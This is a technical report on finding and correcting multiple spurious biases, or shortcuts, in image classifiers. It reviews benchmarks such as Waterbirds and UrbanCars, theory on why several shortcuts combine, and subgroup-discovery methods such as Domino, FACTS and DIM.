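# Finding and correcting several spurious biases at once in image classifiers

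## What it means for a classifier to have several biases

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. It learns its rule from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cow" or "camel", or X-rays marked "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". The rule can use anything in the examples that helps separate the classes, even if it has nothing to do with cows or lungs. Most photographed cows stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe classifiers that recognise cows on pasture but miss them on a beach.

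A classifier can have many such weaknesses at once. It may depend on the background, a nearby object and a watermark, and it may do badly on several kinds of image within one class. Finding these weaknesses without a list of what to look for, and correcting them together, is a newer and harder problem than correcting one known weakness.

### Shortcuts and core features

A *shortcut*, which many papers call a spurious bias, is a feature that the classifier relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so in use. The *core feature* is the part of the image that makes the label correct, such as the cow itself or the body of a car. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) distinguishes the two by whether the feature is always part of the object. For example, fingers appear in many photographs of the class "band aid" but are not part of a band aid.

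The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses *spurious correlation* for a pattern in the data and *shortcut* for a model's reliance on that pattern to make decisions. The pattern can come from the world, since waterbirds do live near water, or from how the images were collected. For example, if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the signature predicts "waterbird". Whether a pattern is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water would be the core feature.

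*Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to minimise its average loss over the training images, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. This objective does not favour the cow over the grass. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the network first uses the shortcut to fit most images confidently. The loss on those images then flattens out, leaving little training signal to push the network towards core features, and the network overfits to the few images where the shortcut fails.

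An ordinary test set does not reveal any of this, because it normally comes from the same collection as the training set. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network does very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes move to other corners, because it had learned to use their location.

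### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The best-known benchmark for a single shortcut is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, but in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Label and background define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

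*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the groups tested. With standard training, a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It had fitted every group in the training set perfectly, so the failure appeared only on new images. This failure barely affects the average because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so a 40-point drop in accuracy on that group would lower the average by less than half a point.

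The 60.0% figure dates from 2019, and such figures depend heavily on the set-up. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) varied the strength of the correlation on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where gender is a cue for blond hair. Worst-group accuracy under standard training ranged from 20% to 84%, even after the study excluded 33 of its 200 runs for scoring below a minimum.

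When researchers know the shortcut and have images labelled for it, they can nearly close the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% and an average of 93.4% for GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group. For DFR, which retrains only the network's last layer, it lists 92.3% and 93.3%. GroupDRO requires group labels for the training images, while DFR requires them only for a validation set.

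### Two cues at once

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a benchmark called UrbanCars with two planted cues. Each image shows a car, and the task is to say whether its body is of an urban type (sedan, hatchback) or a country type (truck, van). Behind the car is an urban or a country background, and beside it an urban or a country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set each cue agrees with the car's label 95% of the time, and the two vary independently once the label is fixed. The share of each combination is therefore a product:

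| Background | Object | Calculation | Share | Per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.95 × 0.95 | 90.25% | 9,025 |
| wrong | right | 0.05 × 0.95 | 4.75% | 475 |
| right | wrong | 0.95 × 0.05 | 4.75% | 475 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% | 25 |

A shortcut that points to the wrong label in a given image is a *flipped* shortcut. Suppose a classifier gets every image with both shortcuts flipped wrong and all other images right. Its average accuracy is 99.75%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. A random sample of 1,000 images would contain, on average, two or three from the failing group, too few to notice a pattern. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by balancing the test set so that all combinations are equally common.

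Each further cue makes the problem much worse. With *k* independent cues, each at 95%, every class splits into 2^*k* groups, and the share of images with all cues flipped is 0.05^*k*. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 8,000 images with four planted cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. If the four vary independently, the expected number of training images with all of them flipped is 8,000 × 0.05⁴, or 0.05, so there is probably none. Alavi can still test that group because the images are composed from parts, which can be combined in any way.

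Worst-group accuracy also becomes less informative as the number of cues grows. In UrbanCars it mostly reflects the images with both cues flipped, and it can't be used alone to tell whether the classifier relies on the background, the object or both. Li and colleagues therefore report separate accuracy drops for images where only the background is flipped and images where only the object is flipped.

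### Reliance on a cue and low accuracy on a subgroup

The literature uses "bias" in two senses, and papers sometimes switch between them. So far in this report, it has meant reliance on a cue, such as the water behind a bird. It can also mean low accuracy on some kind of image, whatever the reason.

A *subgroup*, or slice, is a set of images within one class that share a property, whether or not anyone has labelled it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, give an example from CIFAR-100, a dataset whose 100 fine categories form 20 broad classes. The broad class "aquatic mammals" contains beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. A network trained only on the broad labels got 54.6% of aquatic mammals right, but just 34% of beavers and 37% of whales. The five animals have equal numbers of test images, so the other three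 must average about 67%.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed DIM (Decomposition, Interpretation and Mitigation), the main method for this problem, count a subgroup as *biased* when its accuracy is below the median for its class. This standard is relative. If five subgroups have accuracies of 90%, 91%, 92%, 93% and 94%, the first two count as biased. A more useful definition, which beavers also meet, counts a subgroup as biased when the classifier does clearly worse on it than on the rest of the class.

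The 34% figure for beavers does not by itself reveal a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues introduce biased subgroups as ones that are underrepresented in the training data, but CIFAR-100 has 500 training images of each animal, so beavers are no rarer than dolphins. The network may rely on open water, which many beaver pictures lack, or a small brown animal in a tiny image may look like one of the other mammals in the dataset. Both explanations fit the figure equally well, and they call for different remedies.

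Medical imaging has the clearest examples of the different causes. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, name four: a subgroup can be rare, its labels can be poor, its distinguishing features can be subtle, or a spurious cue can be involved. A network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, a gap that can be explained without a spurious cue. Rarer subgroups are also not always harder to classify. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, images with metal hardware made up 11% of the abnormal cases and were easy to classify, while degenerative joint disease made up 43% and was hard. The original labels identified only 60% of the degenerative cases.

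The same study tested a widely copied network that may well have used chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat collapsed lungs, as a shortcut for detecting the condition. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The network's area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without, which are untreated and more dangerous. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that cases with drains were also more common and better labelled, so reliance on the drain may not explain the whole gap.

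Waterbirds is mixed in the same way. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates spurious correlation from class imbalance and attribute imbalance, in which some classes or attributes are scarce, and finds all three in Waterbirds. Accuracy is low for waterbirds on land because they have a misleading background, belong to the smaller class and come from a group with 1.2% of the training images.

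The inference also fails in the other direction. Singla and Feizi point out that a model could use a spurious feature to classify every available image of a class correctly. There would then be no errors to cluster and no weak subgroup to find, but the model would fail as soon as the feature disappeared. To show that a model relies on a cue, one has to change the cue while leaving the core feature alone, for instance by swapping the background behind the same bird, and check whether the prediction changes.

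### Discovering, naming and mitigating

If nobody has labelled the subgroups, correcting the biases involves three tasks. The first is to *discover* the subgroups by splitting a class, such as "aquatic mammal", into sets of images on which the classifier may perform differently. The second is to *identify and name* the biased subgroups by measuring which have low accuracy and describing what their images have in common. The third is to *mitigate* the biases by changing the training data or the training procedure so that accuracy rises on the weak subgroups without falling elsewhere. Mistakes carry over from one task to the next. For example, a discovery method gives each image a *pseudo-label*, a subgroup label that no person has checked, and retraining with wrong pseudo-labels targets the wrong images.

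Existing records are often a poor substitute for discovery. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information developers have about their images. To be useful, the discovered sets must also make sense to a person. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) require a slice to be both badly classified and coherent, meaning that its images share a concept a human can understand.

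Many methods for these tasks work on embeddings. An *embedding* is the list of numbers by which a network represents an image or a text, and two photographs of beavers should get similar lists. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both produce lists of the same length. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. For each batch of *N* pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers it for the *N*² − *N* mismatched pairs. Images and texts therefore share one space, where the words "a photo of a cat" lie close to a photograph of a cat (*Generative Models*, 2026).

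In such a space, a method can find a *candidate direction* that may identify a subgroup, and use nearby texts to name it. But the space comes from CLIP, and the classifier under study is usually a different network. A direction that picks out beavers therefore describes only the photographs. To show that the classifier does badly on them, the method also needs the classifier's outputs on those photographs, such as its errors.

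### From one shortcut to several

For years most work assumed that each dataset had one shortcut. Waterbirds, which tests only the background, fits that assumption, but ordinary data do not. For *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), crowd workers judged five important features for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They found at least one spurious feature in 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five were spurious. UrbanCars made it possible to measure the problem with two known cues, and Li and colleagues reported that correcting one shortcut often increased reliance on the other. DIM then addressed the case where nobody knows the subgroups in advance.

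A method's rank on one of these tests is weak evidence of its rank on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. Alavi's November 2026 tests include the four-cue cats and dogs test and a Waterbirds variant with two shortcuts, and come with a mathematical model of how several cues combine in one decision.

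## Theory: how shortcuts combine, and why removing one can hurt

Shortcuts are easy to explain when the core feature is hard to see. If fog hides most of a bird, the water behind it is useful evidence, and a classifier that ignored it would make more mistakes on its training data. In many benchmarks, however, the core feature is enough. The bird's body determines the label of every Waterbirds image, so a network could reach zero training loss without using the background. In practice, networks still use the background, and often a second cue as well.

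### Why training picks up shortcuts it does not need

A common explanation for why networks rely on shortcuts is *simplicity bias*, their tendency to use features that are easy to learn. It assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, which is plausible when the shortcut is a stretch of water and the core feature is the shape of a beak. But it doesn't explain what makes a feature easy to learn, or why the network still depends on the shortcut after training long enough to learn the core feature.

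*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the second question. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Its *margin* on an example is the size of this score, positive if the score points to the right label and negative if it points to the wrong one. If one linear rule separates the classes perfectly, many others usually do too. Gradient descent on the usual log-loss heads towards the *max-margin* solution, which is the rule with the smallest weights (by sum of squares) among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

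Puli and colleagues built a toy dataset in which this preference does harm. Each example has a core feature that always equals the label, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. The shortcut's values are ten times larger than the core feature's. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck.

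The model relies on the shortcut because the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1 to produce a margin of 1, while the core feature needs a weight of 1. The shortcut is flipped in roughly 100 training examples, and the model fits these by, in effect, memorising their noise. Each example has its own random noise pattern, and the model can build weights by adding up the patterns of these 100 or so examples. With *d* features, this raises their margins in proportion to *d* but disturbs the other examples only in proportion to √*d*. The memorised patterns don't help on new data, where the noise is different. Accuracy there was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not.

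The proof assumes a linear model, a shortcut with large enough values, exceptions to the shortcut that make up less than a tenth of the data, and enough noise features to memorise those exceptions. It does not require the model to have more weights than training examples, a condition that other work had treated as a cause of shortcut learning. Puli and colleagues chose the large values to mirror the finding that networks learn shortcuts first. Their result therefore explains why a model still relies on an easy feature at the end of training, but not why the feature was easy to learn.

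The preference for small weights also explains why a network picks up several shortcuts and not just the best one. Suppose several features of equal size all agree with the label. Using one feature takes a weight of 1, whose square is 1. Using two takes weights of ½ each, whose squares sum to ½, and using three takes weights of ⅓ each, whose squares sum to ⅓. The max-margin solution therefore uses them all. If the features differ in size, Alavi shows that each gets a weight proportional to its size, even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

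Puli and colleagues instead propose training the model to give every example the same margin. In their toy data, which has fewer features than examples, the only linear rule that does this uses the core feature alone.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue that the max-margin tendency can't be the only cause. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. The kernel splits what the network has to learn into patterns, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. The error on a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλ*t*), where *t* is training time and η is the learning rate, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

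Lim and colleagues work this out for a linear network and data that form round clusters, most of them marked by a shortcut. Patterns tied to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, which gives one precise meaning to "easy to learn", and they keep more weight after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster with share π of the data gets a weight of size π/(*V* + π), where *V* is the average variance within clusters. With *V* = 0.5, a cluster with 47.5% of the images gets 0.49 and one with 2.5% gets 0.05. With *V* = 0.001, they get 0.998 and 0.96. In this model, a small cluster loses influence only because images within clusters vary.

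These weights come from training with squared-error loss, which does not favour the max-margin solution. Lim and colleagues also show that a very strong penalty on large margins gives a network trained with log-loss the same relative weights, including those on shortcuts. I don't think this refutes Puli and colleagues. Their guarantee requires exactly equal margins, which no linear rule can achieve when clusters spread out in every direction.

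The experiments on real networks are weaker than the theory. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-18's predictions matched a "shortcut label" on about 83% of test images and the true label on about 82%, but Lim and colleagues had chosen the shortcut label by inspecting those predictions. Pretraining also mattered. When fur colour was the shortcut for telling cats from dogs, a network trained from scratch depended on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains cats and dogs, depended more on the animal. In a Waterbirds variant with smaller birds, the network first called every image a landbird, the majority class, and started using the background later. Their measure of how easy a label is to learn did not detect the background in that case.

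### The additive margin rule

Neither account gives a rule for images on which several shortcuts disagree. Alavi derives one in a simplified linear model. Each image has a core feature and several shortcuts, and each of these points to either the right or the wrong label. Once the label is fixed, they vary independently. A *covered* shortcut is one that the training data have been edited to make uninformative, for example by giving every bird a random background. The *salience* of a feature is the weight it carries in the decision. For a group of images whose core feature is intact:

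**margin = core salience + saliences of uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label − saliences of uncovered shortcuts that are flipped**

The classifier gets the group right if and only if the margin is positive. Covered shortcuts drop out of the sum.

Alavi proves the rule for two settings, which define salience differently. One is logistic regression with unlimited data, where even the core feature is sometimes wrong. In this setting, a feature's salience is the log-odds that it agrees with the label. The odds from independent features multiply, so their saliences add. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 and a salience of 2.94. Two such shortcuts, both flipped, give odds of 361 to 1 for the wrong label, so the core feature has to be right more than 99.7% of the time to outweigh them. Using the shortcuts is still optimal on the training data in this setting, because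 they add information about the label.

The other setting is the max-margin solution on noiseless data, where the core feature always predicts the label correctly and the shortcuts add no information. Here, a feature's salience is the square of its size. In both settings the model is linear, and the proof assumes every training image has been edited to randomise all the covered shortcuts.

Take a core salience of 1, a shortcut A with salience 2 and a shortcut B with salience 1.5. The margins are:

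| Covered | Neither flipped | Only A flipped | Only B flipped | Both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| A | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With nothing covered, the classifier fails only when both shortcuts are flipped. Covering A raises the worst margin from −2.5 to −0.5, but in the group where only B is flipped, the margin falls from 1.5 to −0.5. The classifier had been right on that group only because A outweighed B. If the four groups are equally common in the test set, covering A lowers accuracy from 75% to 50%, and covering B as well raises it to 100%. Worst-group accuracy stays at zero until both shortcuts are covered, so it reflects neither the improvement in the worst margin nor the drop in overall accuracy.

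B's salience is 1.5 throughout. In Alavi's model, accuracy on images with a flipped background can fall after the co-occurring object is corrected, even though the classifier gives the background no more weight than before. A wider accuracy gap is therefore not enough to show increased reliance, which matters when interpreting the UrbanCars finding that correcting one shortcut often increases reliance on the other.

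One shortcut can also hide a classifier's reliance on another. If the core feature has a salience of 1 and two shortcuts have a salience of 0.8 each, the margin is 2.6 when both shortcuts agree with the label, 1 when one is flipped and −0.6 when both are flipped. Flipping either shortcut alone therefore leaves the predicted class unchanged, but flipping both makes the classifier fail. A test for reliance should therefore measure the change in the classifier's score as well as in its predicted class.

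### When covering a shortcut does harm, and when it is enough

The condition for harm follows directly from the rule. Suppose a group has margin *M*, and a shortcut with salience *s* agrees with the label on that group. Covering the shortcut lowers the margin to *M* − *s*. The group was right before if *M* > 0, and is wrong afterwards if *M* − *s* ≤ 0. Covering the shortcut therefore breaks the group exactly when

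**0 < *M* ≤ *s*.**

In the example, 1.5 lies between 0 and 2. The condition can hold only if some other uncovered shortcut is flipped on the group, since otherwise the core salience alone would keep the margin positive. If the newly covered shortcut was flipped, covering it raises the margin by *s*, so the group can only benefit.

The worst group is always one where every uncovered shortcut is flipped. Its margin is the core salience minus the sum of the uncovered saliences, and each newly covered shortcut raises it. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as coverage grows, even while other groups get worse. Every group is right exactly when

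**core salience > sum of the uncovered saliences.**

So covering every shortcut is not always necessary. Suppose the core salience is 1 and four shortcuts have saliences of 2, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.3. Covering the two largest leaves 0.9, which is below the core salience and therefore enough. Any other pair leaves more; covering 2 and 0.6 leaves 1.8. In general, swapping a covered shortcut for a more salient uncovered one reduces the remaining salience, so covering the most salient first reaches the target with the fewest shortcuts. This order may not take the least work if some edits are harder than others, and the classifier can still start failing on some groups along the way.

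Class imbalance makes the target harder to reach. In the logistic setting, a class with 20% of the training images has a handicap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the core salience is 1, the classifier would get that class wrong even with every shortcut covered. Alavi's experiments on deep networks, described later in this report, show where the rule holds outside the linear model.

Khani and Liang (2020) had already found a different way that removing a spurious feature can hurt, in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. They study linear regression, which predicts a number, with fewer training examples than features. The core features determine the answer exactly, so the spurious feature adds no information. Many rules fit the data, and the model uses the one with the smallest weights.

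In the paper's simplest example, the true answer is 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and the spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂. The single training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and the answer is 2. Without *s*, the model learns 2*z*₁ and gives *z*₂ no weight, because *z*₂ is 0 in the training example. With *s*, the model learns *z*₁ + *s*, which fits the example with smaller weights and equals 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂. If α is 3, removing *s* increases the error, because a weight of 3 on *z*₂ is closer to the true value of 2 than a weight of 0 is. If α is −3, removing *s* helps. Balancing the data so that the spurious feature and the answer are independent does not guarantee that removal helps, because the outcome also depends on directions the training data do not cover.

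With two spurious features, removing one can increase the weight on the other. In another example, a model must output 2 from one core feature and two spurious ones, all equal to 1, and it gives each a weight of 2/3. If one spurious feature is removed, the remaining two features each get a weight of 1, so a change in the remaining spurious feature shifts the prediction by 50% more than before. The core feature's weight also rises by 50%, so in a classifier, where only the sign of the score matters, this rescaling would not change the predicted class. The harm in Alavi's model comes instead from losing a cue that happened to favor the correct answer.

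Khani and Liang saw similar effects in a small neural network trained on 1,000 CelebA photographs to detect lipstick. The network received "wearing earrings" as an extra input alongside the photograph. Removing that input lowered average accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%, but the groups moved much further:

| Group | With earrings input | Without |
|---|---|---|
| neither lipstick nor earrings | 85.4% | 82.0% |
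| only earrings | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| only lipstick | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| both | 95.0% | 84.1% |

In a separate comparison, a network with both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs classified 37.0% of the earrings-only group correctly, and removing hair colour lowered this to 33.3%. These tests differ from editing images because the earrings remain visible in the photograph. In a related test with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models also shrank as the training set grew, as the theory predicts.

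### Why data alone cannot identify the core feature

So far, someone has always known which feature is the core. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that images and labels alone cannot settle this. Their example has two features, which can be thought of as the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit:

| Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
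| yes | yes | 63.75% |
| yes | no | 11.25% |
| no | yes | 21.25% |
| no | no | 3.75% |

Suppose the data come in equal parts from two sources, or *environments*. Shape could be the core feature, matching the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or colour could be the core feature, matching the label 85% of the time in both, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both cases produce exactly the table above when the environments are pooled, so the pooled data can't show which feature is core. Anyone who knew which environment each image came from could tell by checking which feature's match rate stays constant.

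For any data in which a spurious feature carries information about the label, Lin and colleagues construct a second process that produces the same data but has different core features. Alavi shows that with one core feature and one shortcut, any classifier's accuracies under the two processes add up to 100% on images where the features disagree, because the images are the same and the correct labels are reversed. Even perfect agreement with the label does not identify the core feature, since a photographer's signature could appear on every waterbird picture in a collection.

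Information that can break the tie is called side information, and Lin and colleagues set two requirements for it. First, once the core feature is known, splitting the data by the side information must provide no further information about the label. Second, for every shortcut, at least one such split must change how well the shortcut predicts the label. The time or place of a photograph can qualify, but a direct cause or consequence of the label cannot.

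A simulation by Lin and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. They spread data over a square map on which a shortcut's reliability varied in only one direction, and the core feature predicted the label correctly 80% of the time. Their method reached a worst-case accuracy of 77.2% when it used the coordinate along which reliability varied, and 16.8% when it used the other. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the shortcut, the method reached 67.3% using seven other attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", compared with 47.6% for standard training. With only one of the seven, it did no better than standard training.

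When the core feature predicts the label perfectly, it leaves no uncertainty about the label in any environment, so adding a shortcut to it produces no instability for the method to detect. Lin and colleagues consider this case unusual because data generally contain noise, but Puli and colleagues consider it typical of image recognition.

### Whether a model's own record can fill the gap

Zhang and colleagues cite this impossibility result as a motivation for DIM. They infer that finding biased subgroups is also impossible without additional information, which they take from the classifier under study: whether it got each image right, its raw output score (the logit) and its loss.

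This doesn't get around the impossibility result, because the classifier is itself a product of the images and labels. In the shape and colour example, the training data are the same under both accounts, so the same training run produces the same network and the same record. Under either account, a classifier that follows colour, the better predictor, is wrong on the same 15% of images, where colour and label disagree. If shape is the core feature, those are images with a misleading shortcut, and training should give them more weight. If colour is the core feature, they are noise, and giving them more weight would make the network learn the wrong rule.

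Lin and colleagues tested this with two existing methods that use a first model's behaviour in place of environment labels. EIIL uses it to infer environments, and LfF trains a second network with emphasis on the first one's mistakes. They compared these with standard training and with IRM, which received the true environments. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time:

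| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does well when the first model relies mainly on the shortcut, and badly when that model relies on the core feature. A model's predictions can therefore help, but only if we assume something about what the model has learned, and we can't confirm that assumption from the predictions.

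DIM, however, has the narrower stated goal of finding subgroups with low accuracy rather than the core feature, and the record is the right evidence for that. The impossibility result applies at the next step, when someone has to decide whether the network failed on a subgroup because it relied on an illegitimate cue.

DIM also uses CLIP, which brings in outside information from its training data. This can help separate "water" from "bird" and name each, but a person still has to specify whether water is a legitimate cue.

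## How feature spaces are split into candidate directions

A search for unlabelled subgroups needs a feature space in which similar images lie close together, and a signal that shows how the classifier handled each image. The best-known methods use CLIP's feature space and differ mainly in the signal. They also differ in whether they split the space along directions or sort the images into clusters.

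### One separator for each class

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use the simplest signal, which is whether the classifier got an image right. They take held-out images of one class, such as "old" in a task of telling old faces from young ones, and embed them with CLIP. They then fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary that best separates the correctly classified images from the errors. If *x*ᵢ is the embedding of image *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, the SVM chooses a vector *w* and an offset *b* to minimise

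**½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σᵢ max(0, 1 − *c*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*)).**

The first term favours a wide margin, and the second penalises images that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Cross-validation sets *C*, the balance between the two terms. The vector *w* is perpendicular to the boundary and serves as the candidate direction. An image's decision value, *w*·*x* + *b*, gives its position along that direction, and the images with the most negative values are most like the errors. When most of the old faces in the training data were men, the "old" faces with the most negative values were women.

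Errors are usually rare, so Jain and colleagues give them extra weight when fitting the SVM. Otherwise, if a classifier were 93% accurate, the SVM could label every image as correctly classified and be right 93% of the time. The SVM still needs a reasonable number of errors to learn from. A network with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, made so few errors that Jain and colleagues studied a weaker one trained on a fifth of the data. The better the SVM predicts errors on images left out of the fitting, the more consistent the errors are.

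Jain and colleagues prefer CLIP's embeddings to the classifier's own because a classifier can memorise its training examples. For example, a network that has memorised the few old women in its training set may represent them quite differently from old women in new images.

The method gives one direction per class, even if the network fails on that class in several ways. If a network misclassifies both beavers and whales in the aquatic mammal class, the SVM has to put both on the same side of one boundary, so its direction mixes the features that distinguish each from the rest of the class. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they identify only the most prominent failure, and leave separating multiple failures to future work.

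### Clusters that take the errors into account

Domino sorts the images into clusters instead. Eyuboglu and colleagues fit a *mixture model*, which treats the data as if they came from several sources, called components. Each component has its own location and spread in embedding space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels. The model assumes that every image comes from exactly one component, and that embedding, label and prediction are independent within a component. The likelihood of an image is the sum, over all components, of

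**P(component) × P(embedding | component) × P(label | component)^γ × P(prediction | component)^γ.**

The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the probability that each image belongs to each component and refitting the components using those probabilities.

The exponent γ controls how much the errors count. Suppose a prediction is nine times as likely under one component as under another. With γ = 1, this adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the first component's log-likelihood relative to the second's. Differences across 128 embedding coordinates can easily outweigh that. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues use, it adds 22. They found that a simpler approach, adding each image's loss to its embedding as one more coordinate, often missed the weak subgroups, probably because the other coordinates outweighed it.

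Components initialized from clusters of embeddings alone mixed errors with correct answers, so each component is instead initialized from one type of outcome, such as waterbirds classified as landbirds.

Eyuboglu and colleagues fit 25 components and return those whose predicted class proportions differ most from the true ones, measured by the sum of the absolute differences over the classes. If a component contains only waterbirds and the classifier calls 70% of them landbirds, the difference is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. But if a component is half waterbirds and half landbirds, and the classifier gets every one wrong, the predicted and true labels are both split 50–50 and the difference is zero. The ranking can therefore miss opposite errors unless they fall in separate components.

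Domino also fits a single mixture to the whole dataset, so on CIFAR-100 its 25 components are too few for each of the 100 fine categories to have its own.

### Strengthening the bias before clustering

A network that relies on a shortcut may still fit the exceptions in its training set, leaving few errors to cluster. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) therefore first trains a network to rely more heavily on the shortcut. It strongly penalises large weights, which limits what the network can learn, and samples the classes equally so that the network doesn't just predict the most common one. In the linear example by Puli and colleagues, the shortcut needed a much smaller weight than the core feature, so this penalty should favour the shortcut.

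To choose the penalty strength, they train a network at each of several strengths and use each network from the point in training where its training accuracy is highest. They compute the variance, within each class, of the probability assigned to the true class, and keep the strength with the largest average variance. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 99% on the 95% of images where the shortcut agrees with the label, and 1% on the rest. The variance is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.98², or about 0.046, compared with zero for a network that fits every image equally well.

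Yenamandra and colleagues tested this on NICO++, a set of photographs in contexts such as grass, water and dim lighting, arranged so that each context predicted one class 95% of the time. The largest variance was 0.023, and the other strengths they tried gave at most 0.011. In the chosen network, training accuracy was 23 percentage points lower on images where the context predicted the wrong class, compared with 0.1 points lower in a network with standard training.

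The second stage fits a separate mixture model for each class, using CLIP embeddings and the new network's logits:

**P(component) × P(embedding | component) × P(logits | component)^α.**

The method fits 36 components per class and ranks them from lowest to highest accuracy. Logits contain more information than the predicted labels that Domino uses, because they distinguish images the network barely gets right from those it gets right with confidence. In one comparison on NICO++, replacing predicted labels with logits raised precision from 0.38 to 0.62.

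The components describe the deliberately biased network, so a weakness found this way still has to be checked on the original classifier. Blurred or mislabelled images can also produce a large variance, so a large variance does not prove there is a shortcut.

Yenamandra and colleagues also assume that each image has at most one spurious attribute, which is a more serious limitation when there are several biases. Every UrbanCars image breaks this assumption because each car appears with both a background and a nearby object. If one cue is much stronger, the biased network may rely mainly on it, and images where only the weaker cue is flipped could then look ordinary.

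### Partial least squares in DIM

One way to get several directions is to fit the classifier's errors repeatedly. Multiaccuracy Boost, an older method that Eyuboglu and colleagues compared with Domino, fits a linear function to the errors, corrects the predictions, and fits another function to the remaining errors. DIM also works in rounds, but it starts from a much longer record of each image.

Zhang and colleagues train the classifier from scratch and store three values for each image at every epoch (one pass through the training data): whether the prediction was correct, the logit and the loss. Each image therefore has 3*t* entries after *t* epochs, or 150 after 50 epochs. The earlier entries show which images the network learned late, even if it classifies nearly all of them correctly by the end of training.

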